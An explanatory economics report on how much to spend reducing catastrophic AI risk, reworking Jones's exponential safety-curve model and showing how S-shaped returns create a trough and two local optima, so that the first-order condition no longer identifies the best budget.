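# S-shaped returns to AI safety spending and all-or-nothing safety budgets

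## The safety budget problem when returns diminish

A safety budget is the amount that a society, government or company spends to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Money spent on safety can't go to consumption, so economists treat the size of the budget as an optimisation problem. A planner raises spending until one more dollar buys just enough extra safety to be worth spending. This rule works well when each dollar buys less safety than the one before. It can fail when returns are S-shaped, meaning that early spending achieves little, later spending achieves much more, and returns diminish only after that. The best budget may then be either zero or large. This report covers diminishing returns first because the published estimates assume them.

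Economists call the chance of catastrophe the hazard. Some models treat it as a single probability for a whole period, such as 1% over the next decade, and others as a rate per month or year. A safety curve shows the hazard remaining at each level of safety spending. Returns diminish when each further unit of spending removes less hazard than the last. The safety curve then falls steeply at first and flattens out, a shape called convex.

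Marginal benefit is the value of the reduction in hazard from one more unit of spending, and marginal cost is the value of the consumption that people would give up for it. The first-order condition requires the two to be equal. This can happen where the planner's net gain is at a minimum as well as where it is at a maximum. The second-order condition identifies a maximum by requiring marginal benefit to fall relative to marginal cost as spending rises. Even a maximum may be only a local optimum, better than nearby budgets, while the planner wants the global optimum, which is better than every other budget. The best budget may also lie at the edge of the possible range, usually at zero spending. Economists call this a corner solution, and the first-order condition need not hold there.

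### Jones's model

The best-known estimate comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), which starts from two policy examples. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies also value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In a later talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) called this second calculation incomplete because it ignores how much the spending would reduce the risk, which the model includes.

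A representative person has income y and spends x of it on safety, leaving y − x to consume. At the end of the period a one-time extinction risk δ(x) either materialises or does not. If it does not, the person goes on to enjoy a future worth V, which the factor β discounts to the present. The planner therefore chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

where u is the satisfaction from consuming. The first-order condition is u′(y − x) = −δ′(x)·β·V. The left side is the satisfaction lost with the last unit of consumption, and the right side is the fall in extinction risk that this unit buys, multiplied by the value of the future.

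Jones also rewrites the condition as a product. The ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, times the remaining risk, times the value of life relative to consumption. With deliberately low guesses for these factors (0.01, 1% and 180) the answer is about 1.8% of GDP. This is only a rough guide, since the first two factors themselves change with the budget, and a proper solution needs a specific safety curve. Jones assumes an exponential one:

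δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·exp(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, α is the effectiveness of spending, and N is the number of people, which Jones sets to one. A risk of (1 − φ)·δ₀ remains however much the planner spends.

The baseline calibration uses a ten-year period and sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half, so spending can remove at most half a percentage point of risk. Jones calibrates the effectiveness of spending by assuming that one full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. Remaining life is valued at $10 million, or 180 times the roughly $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. With these numbers, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. It removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves an extinction risk of 0.67%.

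### The baseline as a net gain

The same problem is easier to follow as a comparison with spending nothing. Set income to one, so that x is a share of GDP. Jones's utility function (constant relative risk aversion, with a coefficient of 2) makes satisfaction equal to a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption. Cutting consumption from 1 to 1 − x therefore costs 1/(1 − x) − 1, which simplifies to x/(1 − x). On the benefit side, let G(x) be the fraction of removable risk that a budget of x removes. The net gain over a zero budget is

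N(x) = B·G(x) − x/(1 − x)

where N(x) has nothing to do with the population N above. The constant B is the value of removing all the removable risk. Jones scales the value of life down from 180 to 135 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 when the risk arrives, and discounts it at 1% a year for ten years, which gives 122. Hence B = 122 × 0.5 × 1% = 0.61. For the exponential curve, G(x) = 1 − exp(−6.93x). The 6.93 follows from the effectiveness assumption: a year's GDP is a tenth of the period's, and exp(−0.693) is one half.

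| Share of GDP, x | Removable risk removed, G(x) | Benefit, 0.61·G(x) | Cost, x/(1 − x) | Net gain, N(x) | Marginal benefit | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.23 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 29% | 0.179 | 0.053 | 0.126 | 2.99 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.305 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 2.11 | 1.23 |
| 15.8% | 67% | 0.406 | 0.188 | 0.218 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 25% | 82% | 0.502 | 0.333 | 0.169 | 0.75 | 1.78 |
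| 50% | 97% | 0.591 | 1.000 | −0.409 | 0.13 | 4.00 |

The last two columns meet at 15.8%, as in the paper. They meet only once because marginal benefit, 4.23·exp(−6.93x), always falls as the budget grows, while marginal cost, 1/(1 − x)², always rises. Marginal benefit falls because each further dollar has less remaining risk to reduce, and marginal cost rises because people give up their least valued consumption first. G is therefore concave and the cost convex, so the second derivative of the net gain N is negative at every budget, and once N starts to fall it keeps falling.

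This is why the first-order condition is enough here. Any budget that satisfies it also passes the second-order test and is the global optimum. A planner could find it by starting from any budget and moving in whichever direction improves the outcome. Jones similarly notes that one side of the optimality equation rises with spending while the other falls, so there is "typically a unique solution". The word "typically" is needed because the two sides may not meet at any positive budget.

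The best budget depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 5.9% of GDP if only 20% of the risk is removable and rises to 20.8% if 80% is. Halving the value of life lowers it to 8.3%, while counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. Making spending either less or more effective can lower the best budget. If spending a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk, the best budget is 7.2%, well below the baseline. If it removes four fifths, the best budget is 12.5%, also below the baseline, because highly effective spending removes most of the removable risk quickly and further spending then adds little.

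### How firm is the 15.8%?

Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but x is the share of GDP that society gives up in each of ten years. The calculation therefore counts the safety benefit of all ten years of spending but the cost of only one. A check in dollars shows the gap. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk. At $7.5 million per life (the $10 million scaled down for the ten-year wait), that reduction is worth about $19,000 per person, far less than the $56,000 that the same person consumes in a year.

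Counting costs over all ten years divides B by ten, to 0.061. The first unit of spending then returns only 0.42 for each unit of cost, and the best budget at a 1% risk is zero. But 1% is a cautious choice, so this result does not show that safety spending is a poor investment. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, with costs still counted over ten years, B is 0.305 and the best budget is 8.3% of GDP. The formula N(x) uses Jones's units to reproduce the published figure, whose level is best treated as an illustration. The argument for a single peak holds for any positive B.

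The value of life is also open to dispute. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) looked at what the United States has paid to reduce another extinction risk, asteroid impact. Chevalier estimated that about $3 billion of spending had lowered the ten-year chance of losing the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. Assuming constant returns to scale, that spending implies a value of roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. Using the lower value in Jones's formula, without changing the units, also cuts B to 0.061 and the best budget to zero. Chevalier does not conclude that lives are worth this little. Spending may have been low because the public finds low-probability risks hard to judge, in which case it is a poor guide to what a planner should do.

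In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari asked whether investment in safety can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. If it cannot, x/(1 − x) omits part of the cost and perhaps part of the benefit.

### The ordinary corner

In Jones's model, the best budget is zero whenever marginal benefit is below marginal cost at x = 0. Since returns only diminish from there, no later dollar is worth spending if the first isn't. With the exponential curve, this happens when 6.93·B is less than one. In Jones's approximate version of the condition, effectiveness times willingness to pay equals 3 in the baseline, and zero becomes optimal once that product drops below one. A risk of 0.1% instead of 1% is enough to make zero optimal, as is a fivefold fall in either the removable share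 or the effectiveness of spending.

With everything else at the baseline, the first dollar is worth spending once the risk exceeds about 0.24%. Above that, the formula gives a best budget of 0.6% of GDP at a risk of 0.25%, 2.7% at 0.3%, 8.3% at 0.5%, 15.8% at 1% and 23.2% at 2%. The budget rises steeply from zero, but a small enough change in the risk always produces a small change in spending. An S-shaped curve can make the best budget jump instead.

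Jones ran 10 million simulations to explore the uncertainty. Each drew a risk between 0% and 2%, a removable share between 0% and 100%, an effectiveness between 0 and 0.99, a value of life between $5 million and $15 million and a period between 5 and 20 years, with every value in a range equally likely. The simulation then solved for the best budget as though the planner knew those values. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across all runs and was at least 1% in 65.1% of them. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, which combined a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. Raising the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10% lowered the share of runs with a zero budget to 12.8% and raised the average budget to 20.7% of GDP.

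Only 1.8% of the runs give a best budget above zero but below 1% of GDP, so the distribution has a tall spike at zero, almost nothing just above it, and then a broad spread of substantial budgets. The pattern looks all-or-nothing only because the best budget rises steeply with risk once it is above zero. With the other parameters at baseline, it climbs from zero to 1% of GDP as the risk goes from about 0.24% to 0.26%, and few random draws land in so narrow a range. An empirical gap between zero and large budgets is therefore weak evidence of S-shaped returns.

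The numbers do not appear to have changed with publication. The 15.8% is in both the January and March 2025 versions of Jones's paper. Jones's August 2025 slides repeat the calibration and the simulation results. The abstract of the chapter that Jones published in *The Economics of Transformative AI* has the same headline figures as the working paper's abstract. The main difference is that the catastrophic risks now fall within "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. After publication, Gilson (2026), writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, reported an average slightly above 8% of GDP and a zero budget in about a third of the simulations.

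### Diminishing returns in other models

Recent models of AI security and safety often assume diminishing returns too, though they study quite different decisions. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it. The probability of a breach is a/(a + d), where a is the extent of deployment and d is security spending, so each further unit of d lowers the probability by less than the one before. As in Jones's model, the solution has two parts. The firm spends nothing on AI-specific security if the product of the system's capability and the severity of a breach is at most one. Above that point, spending rises smoothly from zero, in proportion to the square root of the product minus one. Choi proves that profit is strictly concave in d, which guarantees a single best level of security for any given deployment.

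*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Its hazard is a monthly rate, summed over an 18-month period of rapid progress, so the numbers are not directly comparable with Jones's one-time probability. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that scales down all later hazard. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Because a square root is infinitely steep at zero, the first unit of safety computing power is always worth something, and the ordinary corner at a zero budget largely disappears. Whether a zero budget is a candidate can therefore depend on which function the modeller chooses.

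Both of these forms, like Jones's exponential, are assumptions that make a model solvable. The model in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) has more empirical support. It assumes that the cost of safety accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety training data, following the scaling laws that researchers have found for language models. The formula is identical to one that Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 for security breaches. However, Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors that more data can steadily reduce, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

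## How a safety curve comes to be S-shaped

The first dollar spent on safety need not be the most productive. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, described S-shaped returns in many kinds of investment. The first few vaccinations against a contagious disease, for example, barely protect anyone else, because so many people can still pass it on. A large enough campaign protects nearly everyone, and further vaccinations then add little. An AI safety programme might similarly need a minimum of staff, computing power and access to models before its work changes how anyone builds a system.

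Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, define a sigmoidal function as one that is convex up to some point and concave beyond it. Their definition also includes functions that are convex or concave throughout. Here, a curve is S-shaped only if it has both a convex and a concave part at positive budgets, so that returns first increase and then diminish.

### The logistic curve

The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic:

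L(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

The midpoint m is the budget at which L reaches one half, and the steepness k determines how sharply L rises around m. Each additional unit of spending raises L by more than the previous unit until the budget reaches m, and by less after that, so m is also the inflection point.

L cannot stand in directly for G, the fraction of removable risk that a budget removes, because L(0) is above zero. In Jones's model δ₀ is already the risk with no spending, so a zero budget has to remove nothing. Rescaling fixes this:

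G(x) = (L(x) − L(0))/(1 − L(0))

The hazard, here a one-time probability, is then δ₀·(1 − φ·G(x)). Rescaling leaves the inflection point at m, where G is slightly below one half.

The formula simplifies to G(x) = (1 − exp(−kx))·L(x), where the factor in brackets is Jones's exponential curve and L(x) reduces its early gains. If the midpoint m is far below zero, L is close to one at every possible budget, so G is nearly the exponential. Even at m = 0, returns diminish from the first dollar, so the logistic is S-shaped only when m is positive.

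The table compares Jones's baseline curve with three logistic curves. All three have their midpoint at 10% of GDP, the budget that removes half of the removable risk on Jones's curve.

| Share of GDP, x | Exponential (Jones) | Logistic, k = 20 | Logistic, k = 50 | Logistic, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 17% | 7% | 0.005% |
| 8% | 43% | 32% | 26% | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 43% | 50% | 50% |
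| 12% | 56% | 54% | 73% | 98% |
| 15% | 65% | 69% | 92% | 99.995% |
| 20% | 75% | 86% | 99% | 100% |

With k = 50, spending the first 1% of GDP removes only 0.4% of the removable risk, against 6.7% on the exponential curve. The 1% of GDP centred on the midpoint removes 12.5%. With k = 200 the curve is almost a threshold, so spending 8% of GDP removes almost none of the removable risk and spending 12% removes nearly all of it. As k grows without limit, the curve becomes a step at m.

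Udell and Boyd use such steps to describe goods that are only useful in sufficient quantity, such as the bandwidth for a video call. A smooth S-curve can also describe a sharp threshold whose location is unknown, because the chance that a budget clears it rises gradually as the budget grows.

The logistic formula describes an S-shaped curve but doesn't explain what would cause one. At least four mechanisms can produce one, and they apply under quite different conditions.

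### Equal steps in log-odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Suppose that a safety programme succeeds with probability p, and that each unit of spending adds the same amount, k, to the logarithm of its odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(x − m)

Solving for p gives the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−k(x − m))). With no spending, the log-odds are −km, so a positive midpoint means the programme would probably fail without funding.

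Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a constant. If a programme starts with a 1% chance of success and its odds double with every billion dollars, the first billion raises the chance by one percentage point, to 2%. The seventh raises it by 17 points, from 39% to 56%, and the tenth by 7 points, from 84% to 91%. In general, a small unit of spending adds k·p·(1 − p) to the probability, which is largest when p is one half.

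The theory of contests, in which rivals spend effort to raise their chances of winning, offers one reason why equal sums would buy equal steps. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya review a derivation in which each side's performance is its effort plus a random term, and the better performance wins. If the random terms follow an extreme value distribution, the chance of winning is logistic in the difference between the two efforts. Normally distributed terms give a similar curve, the probit. For a safety programme, the opposing effort can stand for the difficulty of the problem, and m is then the spending that gives an even chance of solving it. Slightly more effort rarely changes the outcome for a programme far below m, which needs extraordinary luck to succeed, but it often does near m, where the outcome depends on ordinary luck.

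This is an argument by analogy, and measuring progress in log-odds doesn't confirm it. Log-odds are a convenient scale for unlikely successes because improvements that would round to zero as probabilities are visible on it. The logistic curve follows only if equal amounts of spending raise the log-odds by equal amounts.

Whether the curve is S-shaped also depends on which probability p represents. If p is humanity's chance of survival, returns increase only while that chance is below one half. With Jones's 1% risk, survival starts at 99% and the hazard becomes 1/(1 + 99·exp(kx)), which is almost the same as 0.01·exp(−kx), so the log-odds assumption again gives a nearly exponential safety curve. To get an S-shape at a 1% risk, p has to be the chance that a particular programme succeeds, and the removable risk has to depend on that success. Even when the risk of catastrophe is only 1%, a safety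 programme may still probably fail without a large budget.

### Log-odds and the logarithm of spending

Equal steps in log-odds may be too optimistic, since going from $10 billion to $11 billion might do less for a programme than going from $1 billion to $2 billion. A natural alternative is that every doubling of the budget has the same effect on the log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a·ln(x/m)

which gives

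p = x^a/(x^a + m^a)

Here m is still the budget that gives an even chance, and a is a positive exponent. Doubling the budget multiplies the odds by 2^a. The formula gives a chance of zero at zero spending, so it needs no rescaling.

The exponent a determines the curve's shape. At small budgets, p is roughly (x/m)^a. If a is below one, the curve starts infinitely steep, and if a is exactly one, it starts with a finite slope. In both cases returns diminish throughout. The curve starts flat and then steepens only when a is above one, so it is S-shaped only if doubling the budget more than doubles the odds of success. Choi's model of AI security does not produce an S-shape, because its chance of avoiding a breach has the same form with an exponent of one and the extent of deployment in place of m.

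Economists know this formula from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, the competition for prizes such as political favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, called it the ratio form because success depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. He proposed the logistic, or difference form, as an alternative and calculated where increasing returns end in each. They end when efforts are equal in the difference form, but earlier in the ratio form, when the chance of success is (a − 1)/(2a), which is below one half for any exponent a. If m is 10% of GDP, an exponent of 2 puts this inflection point at 5.8% of GDP, where p is 25%. An exponent of 3 puts it at 7.9%, where p is 33%, and an exponent of 10 puts it at 9.8%, where p is 45% and the curve is close to a step.

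Hirshleifer preferred the difference form for many real conflicts. In battle, going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more brings an enormous gain, which suggests that returns increase up to the point of equality. Under the ratio form, a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent who spends anything at all. Hirshleifer thought this fit a uniform battlefield with full information, but preferred the difference form for conflicts with refuges and imperfect information, where the weaker side keeps something.

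The marginal return on the first dollar of a safety budget is exactly zero under an S-shaped ratio form and small but positive under the logistic. Jia and colleagues note that the two forms are the same function up to a logarithmic transformation of effort. They also show that the ratio form follows when luck multiplies effort instead of adding to it, given a suitable distribution of luck.

An exponent above one is easiest to justify when a programme needs several things at once. Suppose it must solve two separate problems, splits its money evenly between them, and has a chance of solving each that is proportional to the money spent on it. At small budgets, doubling the total quadruples the chance of solving both, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. Bobtcheff and colleagues use that exponent in a worked example with a slightly different formula, x²/(x² + 2(1 − x)²), in which a budget of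 one guarantees success. Returns increase up to a budget of 0.613, where the chance of success is 56%, so increasing returns need not be limited to small budgets.

### High cumulative hazard

An S-shape can appear even when spending reduces hazard with diminishing returns from the first dollar, because of how hazard accumulates over time. If hazard is a rate per month or year, its total over the whole period is the cumulative hazard H. The chance of surviving the period is exp(−H), and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), the relation Gan uses.

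Cumulative hazard, H, is the number of catastrophes one would expect if the world could suffer more than one, so it can exceed one. At H = 3, the chance of survival is 5%. Removing one unit of hazard raises it only to 14%, because two expected catastrophes remain. Removing a second unit raises it to 37%, and removing the third makes survival certain. Equal cuts in cumulative hazard therefore produce larger and larger gains in survival.

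Now let spending cut the hazard exponentially, at a rate r, just as Jones's curve cuts the removable risk. Survival becomes

exp(−H·exp(−rx))

Each dollar now removes less hazard than the one before, but each unit of hazard removed adds more to the probability of survival. If h = H·exp(−rx) is the cumulative hazard that remains, the slope of the survival curve is r·h·exp(−h), which is largest when h equals one. Returns therefore increase until spending has reduced the remaining hazard to one, and diminish after that. The curve is S-shaped whenever H, the hazard with no spending, exceeds one, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability above 63%.

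| Probability of catastrophe with no spending | Cumulative hazard, H | Cut in hazard before returns diminish | Steepest slope relative to the first dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | none | 1.0 |
| 75% | 1.39 | 28% | 1.06 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 57% | 1.6 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 67% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 78% | 8.0 |

The last column shows that the effect is weak at first. At 75%, the figure in Gan's main scenario, returns increase until the hazard has fallen by 28%, but the most productive dollar is only 6% better than the first. A planner could treat the early part of that curve as a straight line with little loss. At 99%, the most productive dollar is eight times as productive as the first, and small budgets look much worse than large ones.

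This kind of S-shape is rarer than the 63% figure suggests, partly because spending may not be able to remove all of the hazard. In that case, the removable part of the cumulative hazard has to exceed one on its own. If spending can remove half of the hazard, as in Jones's baseline, the total has to exceed two, which corresponds to an 86% chance of catastrophe.

The other complication is that spending may reduce hazard less efficiently than an exponential curve implies. Gan's square-root returns to safety computing power, for instance, slow the growth of safety knowledge. A simplified version replaces rx in the survival formula with a constant times the square root of x. When the initial chance of catastrophe is 75%, survival is then still S-shaped in safety knowledge, but returns to spending diminish at every budget. Returns to spending increase over some range of budgets only if the initial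 chance of catastrophe is above about 99%.

The mechanism disappears at low risks. When H is 0.01, survival is almost exactly 1 − H·exp(−rx), which is Jones's exponential curve again. Cumulative hazard can therefore justify an S-shape for people who think catastrophe almost certain, but not for those who put the risk at a few per cent.

### Attackers who give up

Some attackers, such as criminals who target an AI system for profit, attack only if they expect to gain more than they spend. Enough defence can make an attack not worth attempting, which reduces the risk from that attacker to zero. This creates a threshold in defence spending, but whether it also creates increasing returns depends on how attack and defence interact.

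Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a game in which a defender commits to a level of security and an attacker then decides how hard to search for a vulnerability. (Games with this order of moves are called Stackelberg models.) The defender can pay to find vulnerabilities before the attacker does, or to repair the system faster after an attack succeeds. The attacker stops searching once the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates reaches a threshold. The threshold is higher when the prize is larger or the search more productive, and lower when searching costs more.

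With repair speed fixed, and existing defences too weak to deter an attack, the defender's best choice depends on the price of discovery. If discovery is expensive, the defender buys no more of it and accepts the risk. At intermediate prices, the defender buys some protection, but attacks continue. If discovery is cheap, the defender buys just enough to deter the attacker. In the paper's illustrative units, the discovery rate starts at 1 and must reach 4 to deter an attack. The defender buys nothing when a unit of discovery costs 2 or more, and buys full deterrence when it costs 1 or less. At a price of 1.5, the best rate is about 1.8, which lowers the chance of a compromise from one half to one third. When the defender can also buy faster repair, the middle case splits into three, in which the defender funds discovery, repair or both.

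The best discovery rate rises smoothly from 1 to 4 as the price of discovery falls from 2 to 1, so the choice isn't all-or-nothing, though it looks like one. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender's total cost is convex, so returns never increase on the way to the threshold. Each further unit of defence achieves less than the last until the curve kinks at the threshold, where the attacker gives up and more defence brings no further benefit.

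The result is quite different in Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*. There an attacker can make repeated independent attempts, each at a fixed cost, and needs only one to succeed. Defence lowers the chance that any single attempt works. Suppose that an attempt costs 1% of the prize, and that each further sum of a given size halves the attacker's chance per attempt. Solving the attacker's problem gives these figures:

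| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts the attacker chooses to make | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 96% |
| 10% | 22 | 91% |
| 5% | 32 | 81% |
| 2.5% | 37 | 61% |
| 1.25% | 18 | 21% |
| 0.6% | 0 | 0% |

Early spending achieves little because the attacker responds by trying more often. The first halving lowers the probability of a breach by 5 percentage points, the second by 10, the third by 20 and the fourth by 40. A fifth makes further attempts unprofitable, so the attacker stops. Returns to spending therefore increase almost until the attacker is deterred, then fall to zero.

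Ebel and Mitra prove that the defender's problem is non-convex even though defence has diminishing returns against a single attempt. They find three types of best decision, and the best investment can change abruptly as the system's initial vulnerability varies. The increasing returns arise because the attacker can compensate for better defences by making more attempts. Modest spending provokes these extra attempts, and only heavy spending overcomes them.

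## Why the first-order condition no longer finds the best budget

An S-shaped safety curve changes one term in the planner's problem. The net gain over spending nothing is still

N(x) = B·G(x) − x/(1 − x)

where B is the value of removing all the removable risk and x/(1 − x) is the cost of lost consumption. But G is now the rescaled logistic curve, whose slope is

G′(x) = k·L(x)·(1 − L(x))/(1 − L(0))

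The first-order condition sets marginal benefit equal to marginal cost:

B·G′(x) = 1/(1 − x)²

The second-order condition, which separates a peak of N from a trough, is

B·G″(x) < 2/(1 − x)³

This always holds on Jones's exponential curve. But on an S-shaped curve, G″ is positive at every budget below the midpoint m, so the check is needed.

Models of security spending often omit this step because, like Jones, they assume diminishing returns. Willemson's *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* sets out this assumption for the model that Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002. Each further dollar must lower the chance of a breach, but at a decreasing rate, so the best investment is the solution of the first-order condition. Willemson also lists a logistic formula from later work that breaks the assumption. In it, the share of the original vulnerability that remains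 after spending z is 1/(1 + γ(exp(φz) − 1)). If γ equals L(0) and φ equals k, this is 1 − G, the share of removable risk that remains on the rescaled logistic curve. The formula is S-shaped when γ is below one half, or equivalently when the midpoint is positive.

### A trough and two peaks

As spending rises, marginal benefit grows at a proportional rate of k(1 − 2L(x)), which is highest at a zero budget, falls to zero at the midpoint and is negative beyond it. Marginal cost grows at a proportional rate of 2/(1 − x), which starts at 2 and only increases. The ratio of marginal benefit to marginal cost may therefore rise at first, but once it starts to fall it never rises again, so marginal benefit can equal marginal cost at no more than two budgets.

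If the first dollar is worth spending, the ratio starts above one. It ends below one because marginal cost grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. So the ratio crosses one exactly once, and that crossing is the best budget, as under diminishing returns.

If the first dollar is not worth spending, the ratio of marginal benefit to marginal cost starts below one. If it stays there, the first-order condition has no solution and the best budget is zero. If it rises above one and later falls back below, the condition has two solutions. (In a borderline case, the ratio touches one without crossing it.) At the lower solution, marginal benefit overtakes marginal cost. N falls up to that point and rises after it, so this budget is worse than slightly smaller or larger ones. At the upper solution, marginal benefit drops back below marginal cost, so N reaches a local maximum. Zero is another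 local maximum, because spending a little is worse than spending nothing.

The first-order condition holds at the trough as well as at the upper peak, and it doesn't hold at zero. The second-order condition removes the trough. At any budget that satisfies the first-order condition, it simplifies to

k(1 − 2L(x)) < 2/(1 − x)

which means that marginal cost must be growing faster than marginal benefit. But neither condition contains any information about whether the upper peak is higher than zero. Both describe N only in the immediate neighbourhood of one budget.

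Economics students meet the same problem when they learn how a firm chooses its output, and many learn only the first-order condition. In *A Primer on Profit Maximization*, Carbaugh and Prante (2011) looked at eight leading intermediate textbooks and found that all eight illustrated the first-order condition for a competitive firm, but only two illustrated the second-order condition. When they asked a class whether a firm that equates marginal revenue with marginal cost necessarily maximises its profit, most students wrongly said yes.

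### When an S-shape does no harm

Increasing returns don't always produce a trough. The marginal cost of lost consumption rises with the budget, and this can outweigh a mild S-shape. At a zero budget, marginal benefit grows at the rate k(1 − 2L(0)) and marginal cost at the rate 2. If marginal benefit grows no faster than marginal cost there, the ratio of marginal benefit to marginal cost falls from the first dollar onwards. The first-order condition then has at most one solution for every value of B, and any solution is the global optimum. With the midpoint at 10% of GDP, this holds for any steepness k up to about 6.4.

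When k = 5, returns increase until the budget reaches 10% of GDP, but the most productive dollar is only 6% more productive than the first. With Jones's baseline value of B, 0.61, the net gain has a single peak at 9.6% of GDP, so the best budget is inside the range of increasing returns. At that point, the next dollar would remove very slightly more risk than the last one, but the value of the consumption people would give up for it has grown by more.

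A steeper curve can also be harmless if the first dollar is worth more than it costs. With k = 20, marginal benefit at first grows much faster than marginal cost, so N curves upwards at small budgets. But marginal benefit is already 1.45 times marginal cost at the first dollar, so N rises from the start and has no trough. The first-order condition's single solution, at 19.6% of GDP, is the best budget. A planner who started from zero and kept spending as long as each extra dollar brought at least as much benefit as it cost would reach it.

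With this midpoint and this value of B, the first dollar is no longer worth spending once k exceeds about 27.6, and the curve has a trough from there on. A larger B raises this threshold because it raises marginal benefit at every budget. So the rule fails when returns increase steeply enough that later dollars are worth spending even though the first is not.

### A worked example at 1% risk

The following illustrative example combines Jones's baseline stakes with an invented safety curve, and nobody knows the true curve's midpoint or steepness. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. The paper's scenario relies instead on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

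Spending can remove half of a one-time 1% extinction risk, so B is again 0.61. The logistic function L has its midpoint at 10% of GDP, and k is 60. L therefore rises from 10% to 90% as the budget goes from 6.3% to 13.7% of GDP, and L(0) is 0.0025.

At a zero budget, marginal benefit is B·k·L(0) = 0.61 × 60 × 0.0025, or 0.09. Marginal cost is 1. The first dollar therefore returns nine cents' worth of safety, and the first-order condition has either no solution or two. To find out which, write it as an equation in L:

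L(1 − L) = 0.0273/(1 − x)²

For a given x, this is a quadratic in L with one root close to zero and another close to one. Because (1 − x)² changes slowly, both converge after a few rounds of substitution. The lower root is L = 0.031, and inverting the logistic gives x = 0.1 − 3.45/60, or 4.2% of GDP. The upper root is L = 0.960, which gives x = 0.1 + 3.19/60, or 15.3%.

| Share of GDP, x | Removable risk removed, G(x) | Benefit, 0.61·G(x) | Cost, x/(1 − x) | Net gain, N(x) | Marginal benefit | Marginal cost |
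|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.6% | 0.003 | 0.020 | −0.017 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 4.2% (trough) | 2.8% | 0.017 | 0.044 | −0.027 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 6.7% (break-even) | 12% | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.000 | 3.86 | 1.15 |
| 10% (midpoint) | 50% | 0.304 | 0.111 | 0.193 | 9.17 | 1.23 |
| 12.9% | 85% | 0.520 | 0.148 | 0.371 | 4.62 | 1.32 |
| 15.3% (peak) | 96% | 0.586 | 0.181 | 0.405 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
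| 20% | 99.8% | 0.608 | 0.250 | 0.358 | 0.09 | 1.56 |

The second-order condition distinguishes the two solutions. At 4.2% of GDP, B·G″ is 61, far above the limit of 2.3, so this budget is a trough. At 15.3%, B·G″ is −77, far below the limit of 3.3, so this budget is a peak.

A budget of 4% of GDP is worse than no budget. It lowers the extinction risk only from 1% to 0.988%, and the lost consumption is worth nearly three times as much as that reduction. A budget of 15.3% lowers the risk to 0.52%, a benefit worth more than three times its cost. A planner who compared only 0% with 4% would wrongly reject safety spending.

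Between the trough and the break-even budget, an extra dollar is worth spending even though the budget as a whole is a net loss. At 5% of GDP, the next dollar returns 1.66 against a marginal cost of 1.11, but the whole budget still loses 0.025 because spending before the trough cost more than it achieved and later spending has not yet made up the loss. The budget breaks even at 6.7% of GDP. Above about 38%, the net gain is negative again, this time because almost no removable risk is left and consumption has become very scarce.

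Stopping at the midpoint, 10% of GDP, would also be a mistake because it would give up more than half of the available net gain. Returns start to diminish there, but the dollar spent at that point is the most productive of all, returning more than seven times its cost.

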